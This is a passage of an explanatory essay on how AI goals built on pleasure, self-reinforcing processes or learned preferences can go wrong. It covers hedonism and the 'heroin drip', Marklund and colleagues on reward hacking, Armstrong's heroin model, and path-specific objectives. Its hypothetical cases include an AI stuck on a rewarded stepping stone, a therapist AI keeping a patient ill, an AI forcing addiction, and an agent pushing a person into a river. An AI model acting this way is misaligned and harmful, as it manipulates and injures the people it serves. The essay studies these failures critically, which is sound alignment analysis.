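The AI could also vary the stimulation. The philosopher Chris Heathwood made a similar objection to Bramble, suggesting that Porky could visit new farms, move on to other animals and try drugs. Bramble doubts that this would add many new kinds of pleasure, because Porky doesn't care about the scenery or about the pigs as individuals. But an AI could stimulate the feelings that come with music, discovery and friendship, in combinations nobody has felt before. Nobody knows how many new pleasures are possible, but the stimulation would pass Bramble's test until they ran out.

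Love might be harder to supply. Bramble points out that when a friend or partner doesn't really love someone, their behaviour tends to be slightly off. They miss chances to offer comfort, or are too patient or dull, and the relationship is less pleasant even if the other person never realises why. He therefore suspects that Nozick's machine could not provide the full pleasures of love in the long run. An AI that acts directly on the brain might produce the feeling without any convincing behaviour. But if the feeling depends on years of interaction with someone who responds exactly as a loving person would, the AI might have to create a second mind that actually loves the first, which would be much less like a heroin drip.

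### Pearce's gradients and the cycle of euphoria

David Pearce would rather raise people's usual mood than convert them into utilitronium, so that they live on what he calls "gradients of intelligent bliss". To use invented numbers, suppose moods now range from minus 10 to 10 and would then range from 70 to 90. A bad day at 70 would feel much better than the best day anyone has now, but it would still feel worse than a day at 90, so people would have a reason to find out what had gone wrong.

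These differences in mood distinguish the proposal from the drip. Pearce argues that intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad events. Stimulating the brain's pleasure centres is rewarding whatever happens, so he doubts that it is compatible with critical insight. He also expects selection to work against minds in permanent orgasm, because their pleasure isn't about anything and they would not look after the world that keeps them alive.

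This is a good argument for gradients if happy minds have to look after themselves, but a powerful AI could look after them. If it was maximising total pleasure, it would then have no reason to allow the bad days, because holding everyone at 90 would be better than letting them average 80. Pearce seems to recognise this, because he says only that strict classical utilitarians must work for gradients "for the foreseeable future". In a collection of forum comments, *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he adds that if he expected a sudden explosion in machine intelligence, he might regard AI researchers who are classical utilitarians as a severe existential risk.

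He also suggests a compromise, much like one a moral parliament might reach, in which utilitronium surrounds a protected region where people live on gradients of bliss. He says most people today would not care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium. He expects people who want to satisfy preferences rather than maximise pleasure to accept higher moods too, if the change is safe and cautious, which he calls a big "if". An AI that aimed only at pleasure would have no reason to leave the protected region alone.

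In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), Andrés Gómez-Emilsson tries to design a happy mind that can still think and work. The essay comes from the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast (as from stimulants or exercise), slow (as from opioids or a massage) and spiritual (from philosophy, meditation or psychedelics). He rejects heroin because of tolerance and withdrawal, but he thinks even a sustainable supply of one kind of euphoria would be dangerous. Fast euphoria strengthens whatever a person is doing at the time. Someone who can normally save for retirement may, on methamphetamine, care only about the next few hours.

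His solution is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens the response to itself and makes another kind easier to reach. Two imaginary people, Leona and Link, are energetic in the morning and creative in the afternoon, and spend the night in a healthy equivalent of a heroin high. They feel wonderful all day but never feel compelled to stay in one state, so they can retain their judgement and keep learning.

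Gómez-Emilsson has evidence for some of this. He analysed moods that hundreds of thousands of people had chosen from a list of 176 words on a social network, and found that emotions form clusters that people tend to stay within. But this falls far short of showing that anyone can change the routes between them, which he expects to cost billions of dollars and take centuries. His claim that pleasure from electrodes doesn't fade is also uncertain, since rats' continued lever-pressing is mainly evidence of wanting rather than pleasure. His hopes for an equation that would calculate how good an experience feels from the physics of the brain, and for an economy built on trading newly discovered states of consciousness, are even more speculative.

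The cycle also has the same weakness as Pearce's gradients when applied to AI. *Wireheading Done Right* defends it largely as a way for happy minds to compete economically with minds that don't care how they feel. If an AI provided for everyone, happy minds would no longer need to compete. A total hedonist would then keep the cycle only if it produced more pleasure than staying in the best state all day.

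### Happy lives or units of pleasure

Another proposal is to count pleasure only when it belongs to something like a life. The EA Forum post with the meditator's comment argues that maximising pleasure is currently a good way to get happy lives, because only living creatures feel pleasure. Advanced technology could produce pleasure without happy lives. An AI might repeatedly simulate the moment when a man proposes to his girlfriend and she says yes, which would probably take much less computing power than simulating the relationship that led up to it.

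Giving simulated people company might also take too much computing power. The post compares them to players in the online game World of Warcraft, where the server has to tell each player what everyone nearby is doing. A hundred players scattered across the map need only a hundred connections to the server. If they all gather in one place, the server also has to keep track of 4,950 pairs of players. Simulated people who interact would likewise have to form complicated ideas of one another. An AI maximising pleasure might therefore prefer many happy Robinson Crusoes, each alone on an island, even if each would be happier with company.

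A hedonist could reply that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness may require a life with memories and plans. The post answers that this would be a lucky coincidence, and that anyone who would reject isolated moments of pleasure if they were possible already believes that something besides pleasure matters. This seems right, and it applies to every attempt to defend hedonism by predicting that the most efficient pleasure will resemble a life we already find pleasant.

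In the comments, a hedonistic utilitarian accepts that the best future might look strange but expects it to contain rich experiences rather than crude ones. The commenter guesses that a mind's capacity for pleasure grows faster than the computing resources it uses. If so, an AI would build a few enormous, interconnected minds instead of many tiny ones. Suppose, for illustration, that pleasure grows with the square of the resources. One mind with 1,000 units of resources would then have 1,000,000 units of pleasure, while 500 minds with 2 units each would have only 2,000 in total. If pleasure grows with the square root instead, the single mind would have about 32 and the 500 small minds about 707. Nobody knows which rule is closer to the truth, and even if the commenter is right, an enormous mind might spend its time on one enormous pleasure rather than on rich experiences.

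Other replies defend the people who hold hedonism more than the theory itself. One commenter expects actual hedonists to be too uncertain about their theory to replace rich lives with hedonium. The commenter also distinguishes valuing people because they contain happiness from valuing happiness because it is good for people. Someone who holds the second view has no obvious reason to create pleasure that belongs to nobody in particular. But that view does not by itself rule out the heroin drip, because the pleasure from the drip belongs to a person.

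An AI that maximised the number of happy lives would create whichever qualifying lives took the fewest resources. This would favour vast numbers of barely happy lives, so the post suggests adding up the happiness within lives instead. The developers would still have to define a life. A brain on a heroin drip would qualify if the definition required only a continuous stream of consciousness, but not if it required friends, plans and changing beliefs. A life in Nozick's experience machine might meet even those requirements. The post concedes that each condition a utilitarian adds makes it less plausible that pleasure is the only good, and that some conditions would exclude the pleasures of animals.

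### Which versions still lead to something like the drip

| Target | What an AI might build | Like the drip? | What it adds to felt pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's higher pleasures | Replayed moments of simulated reading or friendship | Yes | Nothing, if judges compare only experiences |
| Crisp's enjoyment | Minds redesigned to love a simple experience | Yes | Nothing |
| Feldman's attitudinal pleasure | Minds delighted by something trivial | Yes | An attitude that may involve little feeling |
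| The truth-adjusted form | Minds delighted by a trivial truth | Yes | Truth |
| Bramble's varied pleasures | Very short blissful lives, or endlessly varied stimulation | Yes, though not an unchanging drip for one mind | Nothing, since the variety is felt |
| Pearce's gradients, as a requirement | Thinking people with very high moods | No | Intelligence and responsiveness |
| The cycle of euphoria, as a requirement | People who move between kinds of bliss | Partly | Judgement and learning |
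| Happiness within full lives | Happy lives, possibly simulated | No | Whatever makes something a life |

Versions of hedonism that value only felt pleasure still lead to something like the heroin drip, because an AI can redesign whoever feels the pleasure. They avoid this result only if the greatest pleasures require real love, or a large mind with a full life, which is a prediction about minds rather than a consequence of hedonism. Adding truth, as truth-adjusted hedonism does, isn't enough, since it still allows the electrodes. The additions that avoid this result specify the kind of mind or life in which the pleasure has to occur.

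A hedonist might say that these are only conditions on the value of pleasure, not goods in their own right. *Hedonism Reconsidered* offers some support for this by describing a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and runs her own life, but enjoys none of it. Crisp doubts that her life has any value for her. If he is right, intelligence and achievement may be worth nothing without pleasure. But if the same feeling is worth a great deal in a full life and almost nothing on a drip, then its value depends on the rest of the life, which an AI told to produce only the feeling would leave out.

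## Goals that favour whatever reinforces good states

Developers could tell an AI to promote the causal processes by which good states make themselves more likely to recur, instead of specifying the kind of life in which pleasure has to occur.

A good state reinforces itself if being in it now raises the chance of being in it later. Suppose two friends have a 90 per cent chance of a good dinner together next week if they enjoy one tonight, and a 30 per cent chance if they stay at home. Tonight's dinner then adds 60 percentage points, which is one way to measure how strongly it reinforces itself. A spell of sunny days doesn't count, because enjoying one sunny day doesn't make the next more likely.

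The target also excludes one version of the heroin drip. If a pump delivers the drug on a timer, each dose arrives whether or not the last one felt good, so the pleasure reinforces nothing. But if people have to press a lever for each dose, and press it because the last one felt good, the pleasure reinforces the pressing and this exclusion doesn't apply.

### Friendship, learning and health

Many of the things people value most seem to reinforce themselves. Friends who enjoy an evening together arrange another, and have more to talk about next time. Someone who has learned algebra can go on to learn physics. A healthy person has the energy to cook and exercise, which helps keep them healthy. These processes also continue without much outside help, whereas the pleasure from a heroin drip ends when the AI switches it off.

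The closest published idea is in *After Orthogonality*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. It describes mathematics, friendship and art as practices in which good actions reliably lead to more good actions. Its main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that good mathematics of one kind tends to produce good mathematics of other kinds. For instance, an elegant proof may lead to a stronger theorem, and then to a clearer way of explaining a whole field. The essay compares this to health, in that a healthy tiger is likely to be a healthy tiger five minutes from now because its body maintains itself and it behaves in ways that keep it alive. The essay adds that this can't be a complete definition of health, since the same is true of a healthy human and we can tell the two apart.

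The essay argues that AI systems shouldn't pursue goals in the usual sense, and that an AI mathematician should promote mathematics only by doing good mathematics, so it doesn't recommend that an AI maximise any of this. But a developer could easily keep the idea that good things cause more good things, drop the restriction on methods, and turn what remains into a quantity for an AI to increase.

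In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) describe AI behaviour using a similar idea, the attractor. An attractor is a pattern that a system tends to settle into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. They argue that most safety work only pushes AI systems away from bad patterns, and that developers should also steer them towards "positive attractors", stable patterns of behaviour that help people flourish. Their diagram also includes negative attractors, such as manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so stability alone doesn't make a pattern good.

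### How addiction meets the definition

If a state recurs with probability *p* after each period, a run lasts 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*) periods on average. A friendship with a 10 per cent chance of lapsing each week therefore lasts ten weeks on average. The invented figures below compare this friendship with a drug habit that gives little pleasure but is very hard to break.

| Process | Chance of recurring | Expected run | Pleasure per period | Total pleasure |
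|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 0.9 | 10 periods | 5 | 50 |
| Drug loop | 0.99 | 100 periods | 0.4 | 40 |

An AI that promoted the strongest reinforcement would choose the drug, while even an AI that cared only about total pleasure would choose the friendship. In this case, the process-based goal does worse than the experience-based goal it was meant to improve on.

Heroin still scores higher than the dinner between friends if we count only how much each experience raises the chance of its own repetition. The dinner added only 60 percentage points to the chance of another, because the friends might well have met anyway. Someone who has never taken heroin might have a 1 per cent chance of taking it next week, compared with 99 per cent for someone who took it today, so the drug adds 98 points.

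Withdrawal makes the problem worse, because it drives people to the next dose and so counts as reinforcement. An AI trying to strengthen the process could make withdrawal more painful. If that raised the chance of recurrence in each period from 0.99 to 0.999, the expected run would grow from 100 periods to 1,000, even if each dose felt no better.

Developers might require a state to give at least 1 unit of pleasure to count as good, but the AI would still choose whichever qualifying state is most likely to recur. The minimum rules out the drug in the table, which gives 0.4 units, but not a slightly pleasanter drug that gives 1 unit and recurs with probability 0.96. The AI would choose that drug over the friendship because it recurs more reliably, even though the habit runs for 25 periods and gives 25 units of pleasure in all, half as much as the friendship.

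Ordinary conversation with a chatbot can also fit the definition. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that chatbots offer endless topics and few natural places to stop, and that each attentive, validating reply encourages the user to write again. Users who come to rely on a chatbot emotionally spend more time with it, which deepens the reliance and can develop into addiction. Each reply may bring real comfort, which would put the user in a mildly good state that brings about its own return. An AI with the reinforcement target would have reason to build such products and remove any remaining stopping points.

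### Does the process matter for what it produces?

The obvious repair is to weight each process by the good it produces. Multiplying the length of a run by the pleasure in each period gives the friendship 50 and the drug 40, so the AI now chooses the friendship. But these scores measure total pleasure, so the developers have gone back to an experience-based target, and the AI will look for anything that scores above 50. An electrode with a lever that yields 5 units per press and recurs with probability 0.99 scores 500. A timer that delivers the same pleasure scores just as high, so the lever is no longer needed.

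If a self-reinforcing process matters in itself, even an empty loop counts as valuable, such as a machine that endlessly stamps a card and prints an instruction to stamp the next one. Requiring the recurring state to be good excludes the machine, but still allows a simple mind that feels faintly satisfied whenever it remembers having felt faintly satisfied. If that mind had a one-in-a-million chance of stopping at each step, the loop would last a million steps on average, and an AI with this goal would prefer it to any friendship.

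Supporters of this target could value the reinforcing process for the good states it produces, but that turns the target into the experience-based one, and valuing the process itself allows loops whose loss would matter to nobody. They could also value both, and hold that a good state is worth more when it sustains itself. This is reasonable as a view about human lives, but an AI could meet both conditions with a setup that differs from the ideal drip only in having a lever instead of a pump: a mind presses the lever, enjoys it enormously and presses again because of the enjoyment.

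The Gradient discusses a similar dilemma about the value of pursuits such as science. If defenders of a pursuit insist that its worth has nothing to do with its benefits, the claim looks dogmatic. If they point to the benefits, critics can reply that only the benefits matter. The essay tries to avoid both results by treating causal links between goods as evidence that the goods are real. When people defend quantum physics by mentioning the technology that came from it, they mean that physics belongs to a larger whole whose parts support one another, not that it is worth only as much as the technology.

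This describes rather well how people argue about value. But links between things are evidence of their worth only if we already have some reason to think the things are good. A criminal gang may use fear to protect its money, money to buy loyalty, and loyal members to spread fear, and it may last for generations. The essay concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also promote themselves.

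It also sets the stricter condition that a practice must promote many different things that people already value separately, as good mathematics promotes elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems. Friendship would pass, since friends help each other to learn, stay healthy and get through bad years. A heroin habit probably fails, because a dose leads to little except the next dose. An AI that promoted only processes that met this condition would behave much better than one that promoted reinforcement alone.

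The improvement comes from the list of valued things, though. Someone has to decide that clear explanations belong on the list and fear doesn't, and they can't decide this by how strongly each is reinforced. Laukkonen and colleagues face the same question about their attractors. They identify the positive ones by whether they benefit people, and they want users and communities to decide what counts as flourishing. That may be the right way to decide, but it means a pattern is good because it benefits people, and its stability only makes the benefit last.

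### Marklund and colleagues on means and ends

If good processes matter for what they lead to, rewarding the process itself can go badly when an AI maximises that reward, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Developers might still hope that this shortcut is harmless, since parents praise children for practising the piano even though they care about the music.

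Chess clearly shows the difference between means and ends. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains that a player protects the queen only because doing so helps to win. An accurate reward for chess is therefore 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, however promising it looks. Most human aims lack such a clear rule.

Marklund and colleagues study an imaginary world with three states. In the *common state*, the AI gets no reward. Each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability, ε, so the AI spends most of its time there. When it does leave, it enters the *instrumental goal*, where it loses 1 unit of reward. It can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the *terminal goal*, which is what people want and gives a large reward, *M*. After the terminal goal, the AI returns to the common state.

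With the invented values *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, an AI that always tries to move forward spends on average 100 periods in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. It earns 99 units in those 102 periods, or about 0.97 per period. In general it earns ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per period, and no other strategy earns more.

Suppose the developers give the AI a small reward of 5 for being on the stepping stone, because it needs to go there next. If it keeps moving forward, it collects 105 units of this mistaken reward in 102 periods, or about 1.03 per period. If it stops on the stepping stone, it collects 5 in every period, so it stays there forever. By the measure people care about, it earns −1 per period, the worst possible result. In this example, any reward above about 0.99 for the stepping stone would have the same effect, although the goal is worth 100.

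The general result concerns a reward that mixes the true reward of a state with its *value*, meaning the future reward it leads to, compared with the average. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the share of value, the AI ends up stuck on the stepping stone if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, a mixture of 97 per cent reward and 3 per cent value is enough for this to happen.

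Developers can make this mistake accidentally, because people's choices reflect both reward and value. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that sees a woman called Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook more vegetables. But she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health, in which case she would be delighted by a healthier ice cream. A common way to train AI systems is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward to their answers. The method assumes that people judge only what happens within each clip. If they also consider what each clip might lead to, the fitted reward will include some value, and with one-step clips and unlimited data it will consist entirely of value.

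Something like this seems to have happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human preferences climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In another experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for getting closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles around it.

The problem is likely when high-reward states are hard to return to, and some states that are worse than average in themselves are easy to return to and lead to high reward. Marklund and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist an urge, such as the urge to wash their hands, for a minute, and then gradually for longer. If the AI's reward includes credit for each short success, curing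 the patient ends that source of reward, so the AI might keep the patient at one minute indefinitely.

A goal of promoting whatever makes good states recur deliberately gives credit for the means to those states, so the result is a serious warning about such goals. Friends who make up after a quarrel may be closer than before, and more likely to enjoy each other's company next month. An AI that earned credit for reconciliations would have a reason to start quarrels, because friends who got along would give it fewer chances to earn that credit.

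The theorem covers only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of the mixture is probably too narrow for real settings, and they leave a more general result to future work. An agent stuck on a ladder is also very different from a powerful AI running a town. But the example does refute the assumption that a small reward for a useful step can do only a little harm.

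In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to reward progress without this effect. Roughly, the AI gains credit when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same credit when it moves back, so going round in circles earns nothing. This would get the bicycle to its destination. But the method ensures that the credit never changes which strategy is best, so the AI pursues only the ends its developers gave it. If that end is pleasant experience, the AI would still look for ways to produce it with electrodes. If the end is to favour whatever reinforces good states, the method avoids the circling by removing reinforcement from the goal.

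### Armstrong's heroin model

A developer who doesn't want to list good states might let the AI learn what is good by watching what people seek. Armstrong's *Heroin model* shows how an AI that does this could decide to force heroin on someone, even though it starts out nearly certain that people don't want the drug.

The AI can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. The response hardly matters in itself, but the AI uses it as evidence of what the person wants. Anyone the AI forces to take heroin will seek it desperately, while anyone it leaves alone will make moderate efforts to avoid it.

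The AI considers simple preferences, such as mildly wanting to avoid heroin, and compound ones, which depend on what the AI does. There are 20 compound preferences. One of them belongs to a person who strongly wants heroin if the AI forces it on them, but mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. The model assigns values like these:

| What the person wants | Value of forcing heroin | Value of not forcing it |
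|---|---|---|
| Strongly wants heroin | 2 | −2 |
| Mildly wants to avoid it | −1 | 1 |
| Strongly wants to avoid it | −2 | 2 |
| Strongly wants it if forced, mildly wants to avoid it if not | 2 | 1 |

Before it knows how people react, the AI assigns a probability of 0.45 each to strong and mild avoidance. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to a strong desire for heroin, not forcing the drug on someone would be worth 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.15. Forcing it would be worth −1.15, so the AI leaves the person alone.

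Then the AI learns how people behave. It also assumes that people are rational, meaning that their actions always reveal what they want. Only the compound preference in the last row of the table fits both reactions, so the AI now values forcing heroin at 2 and not forcing it at 1, and it forces the heroin.

The AI predicts behaviour correctly, but it wrongly assumes that someone who seeks heroin after a forced injection is revealing what they wanted all along. The injection has in fact replaced their earlier wishes. With the right assumption, the AI would learn nothing from the drug-seeking and would rely on how people behave when it leaves them alone. They mildly avoid heroin, so the AI would assign −1 to forcing it on them and 1 to not forcing it.

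Observation alone can't correct the mistake, because the AI can explain any behaviour as rational if it attributes complicated enough wants to the person. In this example, learning more about people makes the AI behave worse. Armstrong adds that the AI treats people's preferences as facts it can't influence, yet acts just as if it were changing them to make them easier to satisfy.

A commenter on the post doubted that the model leads to this result. The person never decides whether the AI forces heroin on them, so the AI can't learn from their behaviour how being forced compares with being left alone. If the AI subtracted 1,000 from the value of everything that happens after a forced injection, it would predict the same behaviour. Forcing heroin would then be worth −998 instead of 2, and the AI would leave the person alone. The decision therefore depends on an arbitrary choice about where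 to set zero.

Armstrong agreed that the AI needs some way to put the two situations on a common scale. He said he had first thought of the model in terms of reward signals, where the AI estimates the size of a reward from how hard people work for it afterwards. Desperate drug-seeking would then be evidence that life on heroin is very rewarding.

The commenter asked why this wasn't evidence that life without heroin had become miserable. Suppose a dose raises an addicted person's condition by 2 points. They will seek the drug equally hard whether it takes them from 0 to 2 or from −2 to 0. If an ordinary life is worth 1, forcing heroin on someone would raise them to 2 in the first case and lower them to 0 in the second. Another reader imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. Anyone already taking it would be wise to continue, even though nobody has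 a reason to start.

"That's a good point," Armstrong replied, apparently to this question. Without a way to tell relief from enjoyment, the model shows only that an AI could choose heroin, depending on assumptions that human behaviour can't test, and not that it generally would. That is still worrying for a developer who hoped to avoid such assumptions by letting the AI learn from behaviour.

A simple ban on creating desires would rule out cases that nobody minds. Someone in the discussion pointed out that if the AI gives a person a single sock, the person will go looking for another, which has the same structure as the heroin case. To tell the two apart, the AI needs to know something about socks and heroin that it can't learn just from seeing people seek them.

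The commenter also doubted that heroin makes people's wants easier to satisfy, since an addict might want twice as much as the AI can supply. Armstrong answered that heroin was only a first step. Once the person depends on it, the AI could ask whether some easily satisfied goal is their true one and offer a dose for saying yes. An AI that still treats people's answers as revealing what they want could then get permission for anything. The commenter expected that making this argument fully precise would expose a flaw, probably because of the missing common scale.

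A milder form of the same ambiguity affects systems that learn from what people click on. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered choices. Algorithms that learn from behaviour therefore come to favour whatever provokes such reactions, even when people would prefer something else on reflection. The content they show people affects what people do next, and that behaviour becomes new training data.

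*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) draws a similar lesson from research on how media habits develop. People choose material that suits their interests, and that material then changes their interests. A repeated choice may reflect someone's original interests, the influence of what they have already seen, or both. The process doesn't always escalate, and other experiences can weaken it. But an AI that took every return visit as a sign of a good state would count its own influence as evidence of its success.

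Armstrong's AI would be making a mistake if it treated a desire it had created as one the person already had. An AI that promotes reinforcement has even less reason to distinguish the two, because creating a desire that keeps bringing people back achieves its goal. Developers could add a rule against changing what people want, but the AI would then have a different kind of goal, one that restricts how it may bring about good states.

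## Goals that restrict how good states are brought about

A *causal-history requirement* is a rule that a good state counts towards an AI's target only if it came about in an allowed way. Similarly, a counterfeit banknote is worthless even if it is physically identical to a real one, because the mint didn't print it. Developers could tell an AI to promote enjoyment but give it no credit for enjoyment that comes from an electrode or from a craving the AI created. This kind of rule restricts where a pleasure comes from, rather than what it is about, as truth-adjusted hedonism does.

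The main difficulty is deciding which causes to allow. A rule that is too loose permits the heroin drip, and one that is too strict excludes school, medicine and marriage as well as heroin. Researchers have tried to separate acceptable causes from unacceptable ones by asking whether people's tastes changed, whether they agreed to the change, whether their values changed legitimately, and whether they are doing something for its own sake.

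"Process-based" also has an unrelated meaning in AI research. Developers training a system to solve mathematics problems can reward only a correct final answer, or they can grade each step of its reasoning, which many researchers call process-based training. Grading the steps can catch a system that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a grader who read an AI's plans might well notice the electrodes. But the reasoning that led to the electrodes may contain no errors. In the earlier resource example, building them was the best way to meet a target of total pleasure. A grader who marks that conclusion wrong is objecting to the target, and grading the steps doesn't supply a better one.

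### Ignoring gains that come from changed tastes

A video recommendation system can raise its score by learning what its users like, or by making their tastes easier to satisfy. Developers could try to penalise the second method, but they would have to specify which tastes people ought to have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead propose removing the system's incentive to change tastes.

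They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want from it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Someone's political beliefs are an example. If a person's tastes are delicate, an AI's action can affect its score by two routes:

```
AI's action ----> what the person gets ----> score
     |                                         ^
     |                                         |
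     +--------> the person's tastes -----------+
```

An AI trained in the usual way exploits both routes. Under a *path-specific objective*, it gets credit only for effects that follow the upper route, which doesn't pass through changes in the person's tastes. Developers first estimate how those tastes would develop if the AI took some default action, such as doing nothing. They then score every other action as if the tastes had developed that way, even if the action would actually change them. The AI may still predict that heroin will make someone crave heroin, as the AI in Armstrong's heroin model does, but it gains nothing from the craving.

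The invented scores below illustrate this. The middle column uses the person's present tastes, and the last column uses the tastes they would have afterwards. Music does not change their tastes.

| Option | Score by present tastes | Score by later tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin | −2 | 10 |
| Music | 4 | 4 |
| Education | 1 | 8 |

An AI that scores options by the person's later tastes chooses heroin. If the default is that the person's tastes stay as they are, an AI with a path-specific objective scores heroin at −2 and chooses music. But it also scores the education at 1, so it passes over something the person would have valued at 8. If music weren't available, it would provide the education, but only for that 1 point, and it would have no reason to care whether the student came to love the subject. The objective ignores the 12 points that heroin would gain and the 7 that the education would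 gain because both gains come from changes in the person's tastes.

The choice of default can reverse these results. Suppose the person would have gone to university and developed educated tastes there without the AI's help. Developers who estimate this default course correctly will score the education at 8. Likewise, if the person was going to become addicted anyway, heroin scores 10.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets the 10. An agent with a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed gains nothing from pushing, so it takes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider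 this flexibility an advantage, and in this example it probably is. But an AI that treated people's tastes the same way would never make someone a heroin addict, yet would supply heroin to someone already addicted.

Removing the incentive to change people's tastes doesn't guarantee that their tastes stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who became more interested in whatever articles they saw. It slowed but didn't stop the drift in their tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift occurred even when a system recommended articles at random. The method therefore works best when the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

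A brain exposed to opioids is not stable in this sense. Suppose a sober person would rate a first dose of heroin at 5 instead of −2, because it feels wonderful. The AI would then prefer heroin to music based on the rating of that dose alone, and addiction would follow even though the AI never aimed at it.

The ideal drip is an even harder case, because an electrode can produce pleasure without changing anyone's tastes. If the AI's score is the amount of pleasure people feel, the electrode raises it by the upper route in the diagram, which the rule allows. Developers could also declare the brain's pleasure circuits delicate. But music pleases people through those same circuits, so an AI that got no credit for effects on them would have nothing to promote. The rule excludes the ideal drip only if the score is people's present opinion of such a life, not how it would feel, and then the AI's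 goal is no longer pleasant experience.

### Asking earlier and later selves

Going by a person's present tastes gives all the authority to who they are now, which isn't obviously right. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, illustrates the problem with the example of someone who is deciding whether to have a child and expects parenthood to change their values. They could decide by the values they have today or by those they will have when the child arrives.

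Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the same problem for AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's "cognitive state" includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each possible state has its own way of scoring what the AI does. If no course of action is best by every state's scores, developers have to decide which states' scores count.

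Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. The first time, he hates this and scores it at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing at 100. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them has a positive total by the third step, so it converts him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing views should count, and find a fault in each.

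| Whose view counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI makes people easier to please |
| The person at the end, looking back | Any change is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The person at the start | The AI holds people to views they have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI has no reason to help them develop beyond that point |
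| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI can do very little |
| The person now, with an AI that looks only one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| A version of the person chosen in advance as the right judge | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Often the AI may only do nothing |

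Given the scores for heroin, music and education, an AI chooses heroin if it judges the options by the person's final view, and music if it judges them by the person's initial view. An AI with a path-specific objective that freezes the person's tastes also chooses music.

The initial view protects a sober person but works badly for someone who starts in a bad state. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will draw him back in if he comes to his senses by chance. For the same reason, an AI that learned its user's preferences while the user was addicted would restore the addiction if the user recovered. Retraining the AI periodically may not help, because a person it has kept in the same state will express the same preferences again.

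An AI that respects someone's original wishes can still make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one won't make him happy. The AI encourages him and he succeeds, but finds he hates it. If the AI still follows his original ambition, it will keep him writing indefinitely, which the example scores as a loss to him of 10 points in every period.

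Requiring both the earlier and the later self to approve looks more promising because, unlike the path-specific rule, it separates heroin from education. Suppose each self compares an option with doing nothing, which scores 0. The sober person rates heroin at −2 and vetoes it. Education passes because it scores 1 by present tastes and 8 by later ones. If an educated person would also rate music at 4, neither music nor education beats the other by both sets of tastes, so the AI may provide either.

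The later self's approval adds little protection, however, because the AI determines what that later self will be like. An addict would approve of the heroin, so only the sober person's refusal would prevent it. An AI with the goal of giving people heroin would therefore focus on getting them to agree beforehand.

Carroll and colleagues' version of the veto is stricter because they give it to every self that the AI could bring about, whether or not it ever does. Suppose an addicted version of the student would rate years of study at −5. That version can veto the education, even though the student is sober and nobody plans to change that. A more powerful AI can turn someone into more kinds of people, so it has to respect more vetoes. In Bob's example, doing nothing is already the only option that no possible self would veto.

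The scores alone don't determine which self to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story. If Bob were a boy who hated his first piano lesson and loved every later one, many people would think his teacher had helped him. They would be judging what changed in him and how, which the scores don't include.

### Requiring a legitimate change of values

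The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* proposes that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, just as a properly elected government is legitimate even if it passes bad laws.

Ammann (2023) begins a series of posts on the idea by arguing, in *Premise one*, that human values are malleable. The series then contrasts several people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks and goes to concerts until he enjoys them. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological coercion and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, but Daniel directed the change himself and could have stopped at any time. Finley, who becomes obsessed after a recommendation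 system keeps offering videos about jazz, falls in between.

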